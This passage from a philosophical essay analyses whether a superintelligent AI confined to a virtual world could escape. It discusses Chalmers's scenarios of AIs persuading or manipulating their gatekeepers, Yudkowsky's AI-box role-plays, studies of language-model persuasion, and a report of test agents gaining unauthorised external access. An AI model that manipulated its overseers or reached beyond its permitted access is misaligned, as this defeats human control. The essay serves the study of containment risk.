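Chalmers considers four AIs, each with a different amount of information about us. The first can talk to people. It could promise to cure diseases and end poverty, or point out how many people will die in the next few months if it stays confined. Chalmers says that a superintelligence in this position will leave if it wants to. He cites role-playing experiments by Yudkowsky in which a person played the AI. The Spectator recounts that this person, who unlike a confined AI had spent a lifetime among people, talked at least two forewarned gatekeepers into releasing the AI.

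The second AI cannot talk to people but has read what they have written. Chalmers thinks it could easily model much of human psychology and then behave in ways that would lead anyone watching to let it out.

The third AI has only the design of its world as evidence. A world with 24-hour days and ten-fingered bodies would reveal more about its makers than a grid of coloured squares. Chalmers suggests that the inhabitants might start an "unintelligent design" movement to look for evidence of design that reveals the creators' weaknesses. Builders could try to remove such clues, but a superintelligence might find some they had missed.

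The fourth AI finds no clues and knows only that somebody might have designed its world. Chalmers thinks it might still devise strategies that would work on designers of various kinds. For example, it could discover a valuable proof and display it prominently, assuming that anyone who can build a computer has some use for mathematics.

He says that the first two AIs will be able to get out, but only that the other two might. He then concludes that it is "almost certainly impossible" to confine any superintelligence to a virtual world. If you accept his guess about capability, the argument supports this conclusion for an AI that has conversations or a library. For an AI with neither, it shows only that the builders could not be sure of keeping it in.

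### Heylighen's denial

Heylighen calls the idea of an AI manipulating its way out of confinement "a paranoid fantasy". He thinks intelligence requires rich contact with the world, so he expects an AI raised in a virtual world to understand too little about the real one to influence anyone in it.

Much of the disagreement between Chalmers and Heylighen arises because they have different AIs in mind. An AI that talks to people keeps receiving new information, so it is not in a closed environment. An AI that starts with a library of human writing is in a closed environment if nobody adds to the library, but it already has a vast amount of information about people. Heylighen's brain in a vat has neither conversation nor books. Both could therefore be right, Heylighen about the brain in a vat and Chalmers about an AI that can read human writing.

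Chalmers and Heylighen disagree about an AI that has only the design of its world to study, and Heylighen's own theory weakens his position here. If intelligence can develop only in a world with bodies, rivals and culture, then anyone who wants a superintelligence has to supply them, and the obvious model is human life. Chalmers proposed in his reply that designers could simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. An AI that grew up there could study a copy of human society, and would probably understand people well. An AI in a world like Tierra, the block of computer memory in which small programs compete, would learn almost nothing about people, but on Heylighen's view nothing very intelligent would develop there.

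The exception would be a world as rich as ours but very different, with other physics, other kinds of body and other customs. An AI from such a world might be brilliant and still know very little about people. It would probably know some things that hold wherever minds deal with one another, such as that an offer works only if the other side wants what is offered. It would have much more trouble working out what we want. Intelligence alone would not solve this, because a mind cannot infer facts about its observers that leave no trace in its data, however little data it needs to infer everything else.

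### What language models can and cannot show

Current language models allow a partial test of Chalmers's claim about an AI that has read human texts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could account for changes not caused by persuasion.

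Ordinary recruits raised people's agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. The language models raised it by about 13. When 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they raised agreement by 9.7 points. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

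In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

These models learned about people mostly from text and have never lived among them. The results are strong evidence against Heylighen's claim that a system without bodily contact with the world would understand it too poorly to influence anyone. They also make it more plausible that a much more intelligent system could model its observers well if it had a library of human writing.

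They are much weaker evidence about a mind that has never read anything by a person. The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could deliver. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models reply at the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

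A sealed mind might produce claims as fast as the language models did, and many could apparently be false without much harm to its case. But the claims would still have to be believable and about things its listeners cared about. The language models had information about what British people argue about and the kinds of facts they cite. A mind from an unfamiliar virtual world could talk only about its own world, mathematics, and whatever it had guessed about ours.

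The researchers also told the models what to argue for and gave them a strategy that had proved effective in earlier experiments on people. Each reply from a participant then gave the model new information about that person. A sealed mind would have to work out for itself that there was anybody to persuade, and it would never receive a reply.

Even for an AI that has read a great deal, getting someone to release it would be much harder than changing a rating. The participants were volunteers with at most £1 at stake. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas the observers of a virtual world would know. (That knowledge might not protect the observers, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.) The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered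 a follow-up survey five to ten months later, though this fading would give the observers little protection if a single decision was enough to let the AI out.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026) reports that AI agents reached external computer systems during tests in 2026. The agents were not fully isolated, so their environments were not closed.

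AlphaZero came closer to being sealed, because it learned chess without seeing any human games. A system like it can still influence people without knowing that they exist. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people got better at a board game after exposure to AI that surpassed the best human players. Someone who studies AlphaZero's games may likewise start to play differently. This effect on the outside world requires only the observation in steps 2 and 3. AlphaZero does not control who studies its games or what they learn from them, so its influence is not evidence for step 6.

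### Simulations that nobody watches

Chalmers's argument depends on observers, so it does not apply to a simulation that nobody watches. If we live in a simulation, this may affect how long we last.

Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, used Chalmers's reasoning to argue against him. If superintelligence is as likely as Chalmers believes, it has probably arisen somewhere already. By Bostrom's counting argument, simulated beings would greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated too, by superintelligent beings. They would have the same reason to worry about us as we have to worry about an AI in a virtual world, and would probably destroy us before we created a superintelligence that could threaten them. Prinz thinks Chalmers's reasoning is flawed. He also suggests that we may destroy ourselves through disease, environmental destruction or weapons before we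 create a superintelligence.

The philosopher Preston Greene considers a similar danger, that simulators might end our universe because we had developed simulations of our own or run experiments to find out whether we were in one. On this view, even searching for signs of a grid in the directions of cosmic rays might carry some risk.

Chalmers replied to Prinz that superintelligent scientists would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved and look only at the statistics afterwards. He thinks the danger of leakage comes mainly from observed simulations, and that the simulators may be able to make the unobserved ones almost harmless, in which case they would have no need to stop us.

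However, a simulation that nobody observes could still stop automatically. A program could end it whenever the inhabitants reached some level of technology. Chalmers himself suggested in 2010 that the time to decide what to do about AIs in a virtual world may be when they start to design systems as intelligent as themselves. He added that if we are in a simulation, we may soon reach that point too. His answer to Prinz therefore depends on the simulators considering unobserved simulations safe enough to leave alone. He gives some reason to think they would, but nobody knows what risks superintelligent simulators would accept.

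If simulators stopped us because of what we were building, we would have acted on the outside world by causing a change in their computer, and perhaps in their plans, though we would not have benefited.

The statistics that simulators collect are also a channel to the outside, but usually a very narrow one. Suppose they run a million simulations and look only at how long civilisations last on average. If the people in one simulation made their civilisation last 1,000 years longer, the average would rise by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. The simulators would also see the figure only after the simulation had ended, too late for any response to help the people in it.

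### A mind with no outward channel

By definition, a mind with no outward channel cannot affect anything outside, however intelligent it is. Intelligence helps a mind choose actions with better results, but here every action has the same results outside. If there is a 30 per cent chance of rain at the laboratory tomorrow, it will stay at 30 per cent whatever the mind does.

A mind running on a physical computer has some effects on the world outside its simulation. When a simulated woman raises her arm, circuits in the computer change state, use electricity and give off heat. This happens whether or not anybody is watching, though most of these effects are too small to matter to anyone.

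To use such an effect for a purpose, a mind needs to know what its actions do outside. Suppose an AI can send one of two signals, once, and a technician has tossed a coin to decide which one will make her open the door. The AI has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly. As with the random safe, greater intelligence cannot raise that chance, but a single bit of information from the laboratory could raise it to 100 per cent. Real observers do not decide by tossing coins, and the design of a virtual world may contain clues to how they think, so a superintelligence might do better than chance, by an amount that depends on both the clues and its abilities.

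An AI could also affect its observers without choosing to do anything. Chalmers thinks switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide. A technician who agreed, and who believed the AIs in her computer were conscious, would have a strong reason to keep it running, even if none of them suspected she existed.
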